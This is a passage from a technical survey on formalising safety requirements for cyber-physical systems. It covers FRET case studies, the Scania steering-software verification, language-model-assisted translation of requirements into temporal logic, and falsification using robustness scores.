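Engineers can make the braking rules realizable by assuming that no lorry ever follows so closely, but lorries may still do so. It is usually better to decide which rule has priority. Mallozzi does this for a platoon, a line of vehicles that follow a leader and receive its instructions by radio. One goal is to speed up when the leader is faster, and another is to slow down when the vehicle in front is too close. Mallozzi gives priority to the distance to the vehicle in front whenever the sensor can measure it. The opposite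 order would also remove the logical conflict, but a follower could then accelerate towards a vehicle that was already too close.

Checking realizability can take a lot of computation. Mallozzi tried it for a robot that had to patrol an urgent-care clinic, fetch medicines, receive patients and recharge its battery. The program for constructing a controller ran out of memory on the whole mission, but it succeeded on five separate scenarios, taking between 25 seconds and 16 minutes for each.

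A finding that a contract is realizable also means less for a perception component than for a controller. If the tool treats the true distance d as an input, even a contract that limits false alarms is realizable, because a one-line program that compares d with 25 satisfies it. The real detector receives pixels instead of d.

### Finding an omitted case

To find an omitted case, a program needs a higher-level requirement for comparison. Mallozzi calls a set of low-level contracts complete if together they refine the contract above them, which a solver can test. In the platoon, the top-level contract guarantees that messages from the leader arrive within 10 milliseconds. The network's contract gives the delay for the nth follower as

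delay = L · n / f

with messages of L = 400 bytes, or 3,200 bits. At 3 megabits per second, the slowest rate in the example, each step from one vehicle to the next takes 1.07 milliseconds. The ninth follower receives a message after 9.6 milliseconds and the tenth after 10.7. The solver found that the guarantee fails for the tenth, a case the designer had not considered.

Mallozzi then adds the assumption n < 10 to the top-level contract. The tenth vehicle would still get its messages late, but whoever assembles the platoon can now see the limit. The method finds only omissions relative to the top-level contract, so if that contract did not mention delay, the set would count as complete.

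### What NASA's FRET found in aerospace and robotics

The platoon and the clinic are illustrations, but engineers have also formalised requirements that other people wrote for real use. In NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), they fill in a sentence with fixed fields, such as "Upon pedestrian_within_25m Detector shall within 0.5 seconds satisfy pedestrian_reported", which the tool translates into temporal logic. According to *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), only the component, the word "shall" and the response are compulsory. An author can still leave out a deadline, although an empty field is easier to notice than a missing phrase.

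In *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges* (2020), Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues used FRET on requirements that Lockheed Martin had published to test verification tools. One requirement concerns an autopilot's roll-hold mode, which holds the aircraft at a set roll angle. If the aircraft is rolled by more than 30° when the mode engages, the autopilot must set the target to 30° in the same direction. The researchers needed three attempts to formalise this requirement.

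1. **"If the angle is over 30° and the mode is engaging, the autopilot shall immediately set the target."** FRET's simulator showed that this applies only at the moment when the whole condition becomes true. If the condition lasts for two time steps, the target can be wrong in the second.
2. **"The autopilot shall always satisfy: if the angle is over 30° and the mode is engaging, the target is 30°."** This covers every step, but the meaning of "engaging" is still hidden in the name of a variable.
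3. **"When in roll-hold mode, the autopilot shall immediately satisfy: if the angle is over 30°, the target is 30°."** This makes it explicit that the rule applies on entering the mode.

Mavridou and colleagues formalised and analysed most of the requirements, and found ambiguities, undefined parts of the models and small bugs in the verification tools. They needed only seven of FRET's 112 sentence templates. The formula for one of the seven is more than a dozen lines long, which is a good reason to have a program write it.

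A template does not resolve every ambiguity in an English requirement. In another requirement from the challenge set, the autopilot must "latch" a pull-up manoeuvre when the aircraft exceeds sensor limits. Mavridou's *Capturing and Analyzing Requirements with FRET* presents this requirement as typical of how developers write. "Latch" implies that the manoeuvre stays on, but the requirement doesn't specify when it may end.

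Someone has to put such questions to the people who know the system. *FRETting about Requirements* (2021) reports that it was often hard to determine what "operating correctly" meant for an aircraft engine controller, and that FRET helped guide these conversations. FRET can turn the answers into contracts that engineers attach to a Simulink model of the controller. According to *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements* (2021), FRET's formulas serve only as a guide for many other verification tools, and engineers formalise the properties again. They can introduce a new gap each time they do this.

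Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, formalised 146 requirements for a robot that helps people dress. Some requirements contained several demands and had to be split, and others were duplicates, which left 117 distinct formal requirements. An expert on the robot spent about 10 hours resolving ambiguities, using experience from laboratory experiments to replace vague terms with numbers. "Timely" became 5 time steps in one requirement and 30 seconds in another. "A high level of accuracy" in detecting possible collisions with the user became a probability of at least 0.9. Testers can check this threshold, but it allows the robot to miss up to one in ten possible collisions.

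Another of the robot's requirements shows that a trigger can have a gap. In English, the robot must detect when it loses track of the user and stop at once. The formal version is "Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped". If the robot's own software sets loss_of_user_tracking, a loss that the software fails to detect never triggers the rule, so the robot can keep moving without violating its contract.

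### Steering software at Scania

In *Post-Hoc Formal Verification of Automotive Software with Informal Requirements*, Ung, Lidström and colleagues from the manufacturer Scania and the KTH Royal Institute of Technology examined software for an existing product, the backup power steering of a Scania heavy vehicle. The module had about 1,400 lines of C code and 32 requirements written in English and pseudo-code. Five requirements concerned behaviour outside the module. The researchers formalised the other 27 and tried to prove that the code met them.

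| Outcome | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Outside the module | 5 |
| Proved | 21 |
| Not proved | 6 |

The researchers spent considerable time deciding what the requirements meant. Under one requirement, the module must report a faulty sensor if an electric motor has been off for 5 seconds and a sensor still shows flow for 1 second. The researchers took this to mean 6 seconds in total, but they consider it just as reasonable for the periods to overlap, for a total of 5. They settled many such questions by reading the code, on the assumption that it reflected the engineers' intentions. This was practical, but it weakens the proofs, because code is unlikely to violate a requirement that someone has interpreted to fit it.

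The six unproved requirements all involved time limits. The proof tool ran out of time on them, so the researchers examined the code by hand and concluded that it did not meet them. After talking to engineers and looking at test results, they judged that the code was right and the requirements were wrong. They knew of no failed test, which suggests that the test cases matched the code rather than the written requirements. Checks on the formulas alone would probably not have exposed these six, because they were not tautologies, since the code violated them, and the researchers found no contradictions among any of the requirements.

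The paper also contains a small translation gap. One requirement states that under certain faults the module must keep treating the vehicle as moving until the main control unit shuts down. The temporal formula correctly includes the condition that the unit has *not* shut down, but the printed contract for the code omits the "not". Both versions are satisfiable and neither is a tautology.

The work took several hundred person-hours, yet Ung and colleagues say they still cannot conclude that the module is correct, partly because nobody knows whether the set of requirements is complete. They also point out that a contradiction entails every statement, so a contradictory set of requirements would pass any completeness test. Engineers therefore have to check for consistency first.

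### Language models before the checks

The teams that formalised the dressing-robot and steering requirements both spent hours choosing between readings of English sentences. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) proposes giving part of this work to language models. Its REACT framework has four main steps.

1. A language model rewrites an English requirement as several sentences in restricted English, one for each possible reading.
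2. A program works out where the readings differ and shows the engineer example runs that satisfy one but not another. The engineer accepts or rejects each example until one reading remains.
3. A tool such as FRET translates that reading into temporal logic.
4. Further programs check the whole set of requirements for conflicts and generate test cases.

The division of labour is sensible because the model only proposes readings and an engineer chooses between them. But if the model never proposes the intended reading, the engineer can only choose the least wrong one. The paper presents a research idea without evaluating it, so it does not show how often this would happen. In its main example, a rover on a path must eventually reach a traffic cone. The requirement sets no deadline, so a rover that took a week would satisfy it, and a conflict check would find nothing wrong.

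A wrong number can pass every check in the same way. Suppose that someone types 2.5 instead of 25 in the detector's contract:

□[0,5] ( d ≤ 2.5 → ◇[0,0.5] report )

The formula is consistent and realizable, every part of it has an effect, and a tester can easily trigger it by placing a dummy 2 m from the car. But a car travelling at 10 m/s covers 2.5 m in a quarter of a second, so the formula allows the detector to report the pedestrian after the collision. Catching this error before testing depends on how well people read formulas.

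## Whether the formula says what its author meant

A formula can differ from the sentence it was translated from, for example if someone types 2.5 instead of 25. The sentence can also differ from what its author wanted. If the sentence specifies 25 m but the car needs 40 m to stop, even a perfect translation produces a contract that lets the car hit people.

### Intent, sentence and formula

Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, keep three things apart. The intent is what the author would say if someone asked about every possible case. The sentence is what the author wrote down, and the formula is what a program checks. A good translation satisfies

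sem(φ) ≡ I

where sem(φ) is the behaviour that the formula φ describes and I is the intent. The sentence does not appear in this equation, although it is usually all that a translator receives.

Meaning can go missing on either side of the sentence.

- **Between intent and sentence**, authors leave out things they would insist on if asked. "Report a pedestrian within half a second" omits that the report must last until the brakes engage.
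- **Between sentence and formula**, a person or a program mistranslates, like the survey participant whose formula about exceeding a speed of 100 was true of a parked car.

*Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. A requirement is ambiguous if experts would defend formulas with different meanings, and a formula is erroneous if no expert would defend it. Scania's rule about a faulty flow sensor was ambiguous because it could mean 5 seconds or 6. A better translator makes fewer errors but cannot resolve an ambiguity, because only the requirement's author has the missing information.

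### Sentences with blanks

One way to avoid mistranslation is to restrict the sentences. A controlled template is a fixed sentence with blanks, such as "if C holds, R must hold within t seconds", and a program always turns it into the same formula:

□ ( C → ◇[0,t] R )

The author chooses C, R and t and never writes the operators. NASA's FRET works this way, but authors must still word requirements carefully. "Upon C" triggers the response when C becomes true, whereas "whenever C" triggers it at every moment C is true.

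However, some requirements do not fit FRET's sentence format. According to Mendoza and colleagues, a FRET sentence can have several conditions but at most one scope and one timing, and the response must be a condition that is true or false at a single moment. The detector's nested condition, ◇[0,0.5] □[0,1] c ≥ 0.6, does not fit because it has one timing inside another.

An engineer could split this into two sentences: the detector must report within 0.5 seconds, and whenever it starts reporting, it must continue for 1 second. But the pair is stricter than the original. If the detector reports for an instant at 0.1 seconds, stops, and then reports steadily from 0.4 seconds, it satisfies the nested formula but violates the second sentence. The engineer could instead define a signal called steady_report and require it to be true within 0.5 seconds. This fits the template, but the meaning of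 "steady" is now in the code that computes the signal, where readers of the contract won't see it.

### Sixty-two people and a game of capture the flag

A template helps only if its author understands what the resulting rule allows. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well people can do this with signal temporal logic. The 62 participants came from a volunteer pool at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and from formal methods research groups. After a short course with practice questions, each judged 30 cases from a grid-based game of capture the flag.

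Each case showed a starting position and a rule written in STL. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into the red players, who never moved. Participants decided whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win the game for blue. They could answer that the rule was valid, that no plan could obey it, or that some plan could obey it and lose.

On average they were right in 45% of cases, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the rules were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

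The mistakes leaned in the dangerous direction. Participants mostly recognised valid rules, but when a rule allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that many looked for one winning plan and stopped when they had found it. Suppose blue starts at home and the rule (an invented one) is

◇[0,20] at_flag ∧ ◇[0,20] at_home

A player who fetches the flag and runs back obeys the rule and wins. A player who walks to the flag and stays there also obeys it, because that player was at home at time 0. To require a return home after reaching the flag, the rule needs the second "eventually" inside the first: ◇[0,20] ( at_flag ∧ ◇[0,20] at_home ).

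Every participant saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy. Those more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, though the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 participants who knew the field well were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong.

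The game was new to everyone and a wrong answer cost a participant 67 cents, so an engineering team with a month to review a contract should do better than 45%. Still, researchers had rarely tested whether people can interpret formal logic. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed it is easy, and none had tried its formulas on anyone but its own authors. A follow-up paper, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), used active learning to try to improve people's judgements.

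### Translating the formula back into English

Ye and Yin keep the formulas away from the user altogether. A language model writes the formula, and a second program turns it back into English. The user reads only the English version and either accepts it or says what is wrong. In round t,

h_t = C(h_{t−1}, x_t, φ_{t−1}, x̂_{t−1})
φ_t = F(h_t)
x̂_t = B(φ_t)

1. C adds the user's latest sentence x_t to the history h, together with the previous formula and its English version.
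2. F, the translator, writes a new formula φ_t from the history.
3. B, the back-translator, turns φ_t into English. It sees neither the original requirement nor any earlier formula, so it cannot quietly smooth over a mistake.
4. The user accepts, and the program returns φ_t, or the user writes a correction and the next round begins. After ten rounds without acceptance, the requirement counts as unresolved.

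One of Ye and Yin's examples is "The projector blackout blind must remain closed for the next 5 minutes." A small model first translated this as ◇[0,300] closed, which is satisfied even if the blind stays open for 299 seconds and then closes. The error was obvious in the English back-translation, in which the blind is closed "at some point within the next 300 seconds", and the simulated user replied that it must stay closed throughout. The model then changed one symbol to give □[0,300] closed, which the user accepted in the second round.

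The approach assumes that translating a formula into natural language is easier than translating a sentence into a formula, since the sentence may have several readings. A formula has only one, and its numbers and operators can be copied directly into the translation.

### Five hundred requirements

Ye and Yin tested seven Qwen language models on 500 requirements written by experts in driver assistance, drones, smart homes and automated warehouse vehicles. The last column of the table comes from a separate study with real users, in which each model received the same 40 requirements.

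| Model | Right at the first attempt | Accepted within ten rounds | Corrections per requirement | Accepted by real users (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.8% | 7.8% | 8.34 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.6% | 48.0% | 5.34 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 76.0% | 2.83 | 25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.4% | 98.0% | 0.41 | 40 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 81.4% | 99.0% | 0.32 | 38 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 89.0% | 99.2% | 0.20 | 37 |
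| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.6% | 99.2% | 0.19 | 39 |

The strongest models reached about 89% without corrections, and the four larger ones reached 98.0 to 99.2% with them. The two middle-sized models gained about 30 percentage points. The smallest gained almost nothing because it could not use the corrections. Given a requirement to keep a fan running for 240 seconds, it wrote a formula for "at all times" and repeated it for ten rounds, apart from one unreadable attempt.

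Part of the gain comes from the content of the corrections, not just from extra attempts. On a separate set of cases, Ye and Yin replaced each correction with a message that the formula was wrong and the model should try again. Qwen2.5-7B then got 50.0% right instead of 76.0%, and Qwen3.8-Max got 89.9% instead of 99.5%.

No people took part in the main test. Three language models compared each back-translation with the requirement and decided by majority vote whether to accept the formula, and a simulated user wrote the corrections. The "accepted" column therefore counts the formulas this panel approved, and the column before it counts the correct formulas. Experts examined 634 formulas that the panel had accepted and found 629 (99.2%) correct.

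When Ye and Yin made the judge less reliable, so that it wrongly accepted 10% of the time, the share of formulas accepted with Qwen2.5-7B rose to 92.0%, but the share that were right fell from 76.0% to 62.5%. If a weak translator produces ten wrong formulas in a row, a judge that accepts each one with a probability of 10% will accept at least one of them 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

In Ye and Yin's study with real users, 202 of 280 sessions ended in acceptance, including 154 of the 160 with the four larger models. But the expert audit covered only formulas that the panel had accepted, so nobody knows how many of the 202 were right. Siu's participants were inclined to approve bad rules, and Ye and Yin's users may have been too.

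### Slips in the published examples

Two of the accepted formulas that Ye and Yin print deserve a second look. One requirement was that whenever the driver presses the hazard switch or the car places an emergency call, the hazard lights must start flashing within 0.5 seconds. After seven rounds the panel accepted

( switch → ◇[0,0.5] flash ) ∧ ( call → ◇[0,0.5] flash )

As printed, the formula lacks the "always" that began all the earlier candidates. It therefore applies only at time 0 and doesn't require any lights to come on if the driver presses the switch a minute later.

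In the other example, a drone must reach an altitude of 78 to 82 m within 40 seconds and stay there for the next 5 minutes. The first candidate was

◇[0,40] ( in_band ∧ □[0,300] in_band )

which seems a fair translation. The simulated user objected that the 5 minutes must start when the drone arrives and not at time 0, but the formula already had them start on arrival. Seven rounds later, the panel accepted a formula that requires the drone to be outside the band until it is inside and stays there. As the paper defines "until", the first condition must still hold at the moment when the second becomes true, so the drone would have to be outside and inside the band at once. No flight could satisfy this. Many authors define "until" without that last moment, and the formula then makes sense. The contradiction check from the previous section would have raised the question in seconds, and it costs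 the user nothing.

Back-translation can also fail. For a rule about charging a battery when solar generation is greater than demand, the first formula was correct, but the back-translator translated "greater than" as "not equal to". The simulated user objected, the translator produced the same correct formula again, and this went on for ten rounds.

### Matching a sentence and foreseeing its consequences

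People in Siu's study did badly at reading STL, even as English text, but English versions of STL formulas worked very well in Ye and Yin's study. The results are compatible because the tasks differ. Ye and Yin's users and judges decided whether two English sentences had the same meaning. Siu's participants had to work out whether anything a single rule permitted could go wrong, which meant considering every possible plan, including those nobody would think of.

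The detector's first contract shows how an author can correctly confirm that a formula matches a sentence but miss a gap in the sentence itself. The author writes, "Whenever a pedestrian is within 25 m, report them within half a second." The translator produces the contract's formula, and the back-translation reads, "Whenever the distance is at most 25 m, the confidence reaches at least 0.6 within half a second." The author finds that the two sentences match and correctly accepts the translation. However, the formula still allows the confidence to collapse before the brakes engage. The author did not think of this when writing the sentence and is unlikely to notice it when reading a paraphrase.

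Back-translation therefore mainly helps correct mismatches between the sentence and the formula. The test cases also focus on these mismatches, since only 43 of the 500 requirements lacked information that the formula needed. For those 43, the simulated user worked from a complete sentence that an expert had supplied, so the "intent" was still text. Ye and Yin argue, plausibly, that authors would correct omissions at once "upon seeing the consequences", but a restated sentence does not show the consequences.

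### Asking about runs

A run does show them. Siu and colleagues themselves suggest putting example plans next to a rule. They also reanalysed a study by Greenman and colleagues, in which students and researchers judged whether a single run satisfied a formula in linear temporal logic, a relative of STL that counts steps instead of seconds. Those participants did better than the capture-the-flag players. (They also had some training in the logic and only two answers to choose from, so the comparison is a rough one.)

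Mendoza and colleagues' method lets users choose between formulas by looking only at runs. A language model first breaks a requirement into parts and proposes several FRET phrases for each part. As in the REACT framework, a program then shows the user distinguishing traces, which are runs that some candidates allow and others rule out, and the user accepts or rejects each run.

The running example is the Lockheed Martin requirement to latch a pull-up manoeuvre when the aircraft exceeds its sensor limits. One question is whether "exceeding" means "upon limit" or "whenever limit". Suppose the pull-up must be active one step after the trigger.

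| Step | Limit exceeded? | Pull-up active? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | no |

"Upon limit" allows this run, because the limit was first exceeded at step 1 and the pull-up followed at step 2. "Whenever limit" forbids it, because the limit was still exceeded at step 2, so the pull-up should also be active at step 3. A pilot can judge whether the run should be allowed without knowing that the two words differ.

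The program picks traces that split the candidates roughly in half, so each answer rules out about half of them. Narrowing 16 candidates to one takes about four answers, whereas an earlier method that compared candidates in pairs could take 15. Mendoza and colleagues tested REACT on five sets of real requirements, from fields such as aeronautics, health care and robotics. Translation was 1.57 times as accurate as with existing methods. For requirements with more than ten candidates, REACT reduced the checking users had to do by a factor of 2.52 on average.

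### Learning a formula from yes and no

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, find a formula in linear temporal logic for finite runs without starting from a natural-language sentence. Their program lists all formulas up to a certain size, sometimes several million, and finds the right one by asking a person, the "teacher", to label runs as acceptable or not.

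1. The teacher labels a few initial runs, and the program discards every formula that disagrees with a label.
2. The program takes one of the smallest remaining formulas as its hypothesis and picks a rival.
3. It searches for a run on which the two disagree. If there is none, they mean the same thing and it drops the rival without asking.
4. Otherwise the teacher labels that run. The label eliminates the hypothesis or the rival, along with every other formula that disagrees with it.
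5. When no remaining formula differs from the hypothesis, the program returns it.

In one example, a robot picks up objects and delivers them, and the program must find the rule that each pickup leads to a later delivery with no other pickup in between. At one point, the program hypothesizes only that some delivery follows each pickup. It shows the teacher the run "pickup, pickup, deliver". The hypothesis allows this run, since a delivery comes after both pickups, but the teacher rejects it, so the program discards the hypothesis. A user who had written "deliver everything you pick up" might never have thought to rule out a second pickup before the first delivery.

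The program can also prompt for a hint in ordinary language, such as whether something required is missing. In this example, it needed 16 labels with the hint that a delivery should follow a pickup, and 20 without the hint.

Roy and Huang tried the method on 36 target formulas, 16 of them in small simulated worlds such as an office or a taxi grid. When the program compared the hypothesis with every rival, it found every target. It needed an average of 16.2 labels for unrestricted runs and 12.5 in the simulated worlds, counting the initial sample of ten runs. The largest formulas, which had up to 5.1 million rivals, took 20.9 labels on average. That is about what repeated halving would require, since 23 halvings reduce 5.1 million rivals to one and many of the rivals are equivalent.

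When the program compared the hypothesis with only three rival formulas before stopping, it sometimes stopped at the wrong formula. In the simulated worlds, it succeeded in only 40 to 64 of 80 runs, depending on the order of the rivals. Wrong hints did no harm when the program used them only to order the comparisons, but its success rate fell to between 54% and 74% when it used them to exclude formulas.

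These teachers were all programs that knew the target and never made a mistake. A human teacher who mislabels one run permanently eliminates the right formula. If each label independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of getting all 16 right is only 44% (0.95¹⁶). Roy and Huang list human users and unreliable labels as future work. Asking the same question twice, or letting the user take back an answer, seems an obvious first step.

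### Tests tied to single requirements

Distinguishing traces compare candidates with each other, so they cannot reveal a mistake that all the candidates share. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026; the two researchers named Ye are different people) starts from the requirement instead. Its system, VeriSpecGen, writes contracts for ordinary software functions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Each contract has a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the output, which correspond to the assumption and the guarantee in a contract for a car.

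A language model splits the description of a function into single requirements. For a function that finds the most frequent element in a list, for example, the requirements are that the list must not be empty, that no other element may occur more often than the answer, and that a stated rule settles ties. The model then writes three kinds of test for each requirement.

- A correct input and output, which the contract must accept.
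- An invalid input, such as an empty list, which the precondition must reject.
- A valid input with a wrong output, which the postcondition must reject.

For each test, the system uses Lean to try to prove that the contract gives the right verdict. If the proof attempt is inconclusive, another language model judges the test instead. The system also records which requirement each test belongs to. In the example, the first contract wrongly accepts the answer 2 for the list [1, 2]. Both numbers occur once, so the tie rule applies, and it makes 2 the wrong answer. Since the failed test belongs to the tie rule, the model rewrites only that part of the postcondition. Once all tests pass, the model tries to invent more tests that break the contract.

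Verina is a set of programming problems with private tests for contracts. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a correct contract in 59.0% of attempts on its own and in 86.6% with VeriSpecGen. A much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, improved only from 15.8% to 23.0%.

The link between tests and requirements matters a good deal. When Ye and colleagues left out both the split into single requirements and the record of which requirement each test checks, Opus 4.5 reached 73.8%. A mid-sized Qwen model fell to 20.9%, well below its 29.3% with no tests. Apparently, the list of failures hurt the Qwen model's performance because it didn't show which requirement each failure concerned.

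An engineer could write the same three kinds of test for the detector. With the pedestrian at 20 m, the contract should accept a run in which the detector reports after 0.3 seconds and reject one in which it reports after 0.8 seconds. The contract's assumptions should exclude a car at 62 km/h on a wet road if the proof covered only dry roads. The contract with the mistyped 2.5 would fail the second test because it doesn't require a report for a pedestrian at 20 m.

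But the tests require someone to know the right verdicts. In VeriSpecGen's evaluation, the correct outputs came from a program that a language model had written from the same description. If the model misreads the tie rule, the program, the tests and the contract can all be wrong in the same way. The private tests show that this happened too rarely to cancel the gains, at least for programming problems with clear descriptions. For an ambiguous safety requirement, it would be wiser to show the tests to the person who wrote the requirement.

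Even an engineer who judges test runs sees only what the tests describe. Ye and Yin point out that a phrase such as "a blue ball" does not give a program the measurements that count as one, and none of these methods supplies that definition. For example, a run might read "pedestrian at 20 m, no report for 2 seconds". An engineer who counts wheelchair users as pedestrians and one who has never thought about them would both reject it, and both would get the same formula.

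## Searching for scenarios that break the contract

An engineer who judges example runs can only judge the ones somebody thought to include. To find failures nobody has imagined, engineers have a program vary a simulated scenario thousands of times and look for a run that violates the contract. They call this search falsification and the violating run a counterexample.

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, make this search the second step of a design-time loop for reducing specification gaps.

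1. **Derive properties from hazards.** Engineers start from the safety goals of ISO 26262 and the AI-specific risks of ISO/PAS 8800. They write candidate formulas with explicit limits on times and quantities.
2. **Stress the properties.** They generate scenarios that try to violate the formulas without leaving the operational design domain (ODD).
3. **Refine the properties.** They judge each violation and adjust the formulas' thresholds and time windows.

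The second step uses sensor faults (missing readings, a sensor stuck at its maximum, a constant error), difficult surroundings (rain, fog, glare, partly hidden people) and distribution shift (inputs that differ from the training data). In their test of a pedestrian detector, Yang and Wang varied the rain, fog and angle of the sun, and partly hid pedestrians behind street furniture.

A sensor fault can hide a violation as well as cause one. If a faulty radar adds 2 m to every distance, a pedestrian at 29 m appears to be at 31 m, and a contract that applies within 30 m holds vacuously. The program should therefore evaluate the contract with the true distance, which the simulator supplies. The limits of the ODD also need numerical values. Yang and Wang set rain on a scale from 0 to 100, and an ODD that allows "light rain" does not specify where on that scale a search program should stop.

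### A score for each run

One of Yang and Wang's example contracts is

□ ( (dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) → ◇[0,0.1] conf > 0.8 )

A formula might require that whenever a pedestrian is less than 30 m away, the detector's confidence exceeds 0.8 at some moment within the next tenth of a second. A run's robustness score is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models* (Jin, Donzé and colleagues, 2013) sets out the most common rules for calculating this score.

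| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| x > c | x − c |
| x < c | c − x |
| not φ | the robustness of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two |
| always φ | the smallest value in the time window |
| eventually φ | the largest value in the time window |

"If A then B" has no row because it means the same as "not A, or B". For an object that is known to be a pedestrian, the score at each moment is therefore

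max( dist − 30, best − 0.8 )

where "best" is the highest confidence in the next 0.1 seconds. The robustness of the whole run is the lowest of these scores. If the worst moment comes when the pedestrian is 20 m away and the best confidence is 0.85, the robustness is max(−10, 0.05) = 0.05, so the detector has passed by a margin of 0.05.

When a formula refers to only one kind of quantity, its robustness has a clear meaning. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a more expressive relative of STL. The formula requires a signal to settle to within 0.5 of some constant level and stay there for 8 time units. The signal's steadiest stretch of that length varies between 1.75 and 3.0. The best level, 2.375, still leaves deviations of up to 0.625, so the robustness is 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125. Lowering the peak and raising the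 troughs by 0.125 would be just enough to satisfy the requirement.

### Falsification as minimisation

A search program can now look for the lowest score. If u is a scenario, S(u) the simulated run that results and ρ the robustness, the program tries to find

min ρ(φ, S(u)) over all permitted scenarios u.

Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) describe the usual search loop in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*. The program proposes a scenario, simulates it, calculates its robustness score and uses all the scores so far to propose the next scenario. It stops when it finds a negative score, which means the scenario is a counterexample, or when it has used up its budget of simulations.

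Suppose, using invented figures, that the worst confidence margin is 0.15 at a fog setting of 20 and 0.06 at 40. Both runs pass, but the falling margin is a reason to try thicker fog, and at 60 the run fails with a margin of −0.02. Pass/fail results alone would have given the search no reason to try thicker fog. The detector can be a black box, since the program needs only its outputs.

Guidance of this kind matters because even simple inputs allow too many combinations to test them all. In *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Hoxha, Dokhanchi and Fainekos (2015) test a simulated car with an automatic gearbox. They reduce a 30-second drive to six throttle positions, one for every 5 seconds. Even if each position could take only eleven values (0, 10, 20, ..., 100), there would be 11⁶, or almost 1.8 million, different drives.

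No general method is certain to find the lowest score. A search that always moves towards lower scores can get stuck where every small change raises the score, even though a violation exists elsewhere. Jin and colleagues therefore start from many random scenarios and improve each one separately. They also had trouble with conditions on discrete states, such as "the car is in second gear". A small change to the throttle usually leaves the gear the same, so the score doesn't change and gives the search no direction. Random sampling worked better for one such requirement. An object's class label would cause the same difficulty in a contract for a detector.

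If each simulation is slow, the program can learn to predict robustness scores. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) trains two neural networks during the search. One predicts a test's score without running it, and the other proposes tests with low predicted scores. The program simulates only promising proposals and adds the true results to the training data. It also runs some tests at random to avoid relying too much on poor predictions.

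### Metres and confidence on one scale

Yang and Wang's contract combines metres with confidence, and the standard score then becomes misleading. Here are two violations.

| | Pedestrian at 20 m | Pedestrian at 29.99 m |
|---|---|---|
| Best confidence within 0.1 s | 0.74 | 0.2 |
| dist − 30 | −10 | −0.01 |
| best − 0.8 | −0.06 | −0.6 |
| Robustness (the larger of the two) | −0.06 | −0.01 |

In the first case the detector nearly reaches the required confidence. In the second its confidence that anyone is there is very low, yet the search ranks this as the milder violation because moving the pedestrian back by a centimetre would end it. If the engineer measures distance in millimetres instead, the second pedestrian's distance margin becomes −10 and the robustness −0.6, while the first case remains at −0.06, so the ranking reverses. Chalupa and colleagues point out that such mixed scores have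 no direct physical meaning, and suggest normalising each quantity by its known operating range.

*Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) gives an example where scaling the margins helps. A robot's position, which ranges from 0 to 10, must be above 5, and its battery, which ranges from 0 to 100, must be above 30. At position 6, the robustness is 1 whether the battery is at 100 or 31. After dividing each margin by the width of its range, the position contributes 0.1 and a battery at 31 contributes 0.01, so the score shows that the battery is nearly too low.

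Other tools rescale differently.

- *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* divides the score by the maximum possible margin for whichever part of the formula determined it. In its example, either the speed must stay below 50 or the engine must exceed 2,700 revolutions per minute. The speed never exceeds 5, which leaves a comfortable margin of 45. Dividing by the engine's maximum margin of 2,100 gives 0.02, as if the run had nearly failed. Dividing by the maximum for speed, 50, gives 0.9. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) uses the same scaling, which requires known ranges for all the system's inputs and outputs.
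- *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) applies the function tanh, which squeezes every margin into the range from −1 to 1. This prevents a few enormous values from dominating when a program learns from the scores.

None of these methods ranks the two pedestrians correctly. Dividing distance by a range of 100 m makes the second violation look even milder, at −0.0001. The second method gives every violation a score of 0, so it can't be used to compare them, although it works for a search that stops at the first violation. Tanh never changes a ranking, because larger margins stay larger. The ranking is wrong because "or" takes the larger margin, so a pedestrian who is only just within 30 m always produces a mild score.

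Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini do not combine the margins. Their program works on one part of the formula at a time, and when it works on confidence it considers only the moments when the pedestrian is within 30 m. The two cases then score −0.06 and −0.6, which is the right order. The approach relies on a search that can bring a pedestrian within 30 m fairly easily, since otherwise there are no moments to score.

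To decide which part to work on next, the program uses a method designed for a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts. It favours the part on which it has made most progress but occasionally tries the other. It measures progress as

(highest score so far − latest score) / highest score so far

Progress is 0.75 if the distance margin has fallen from 12 m to 3 m, and 0.2 if the confidence margin has fallen from 0.15 to 0.12. Both are fractions of the starting margin, so the units cancel. In the researchers' experiments, rescaling one signal reduced successful searches by Breach, a standard falsification tool, from 30 to none on two specifications. Such changes barely affected their own method.

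### Plausible scenarios and likely failures

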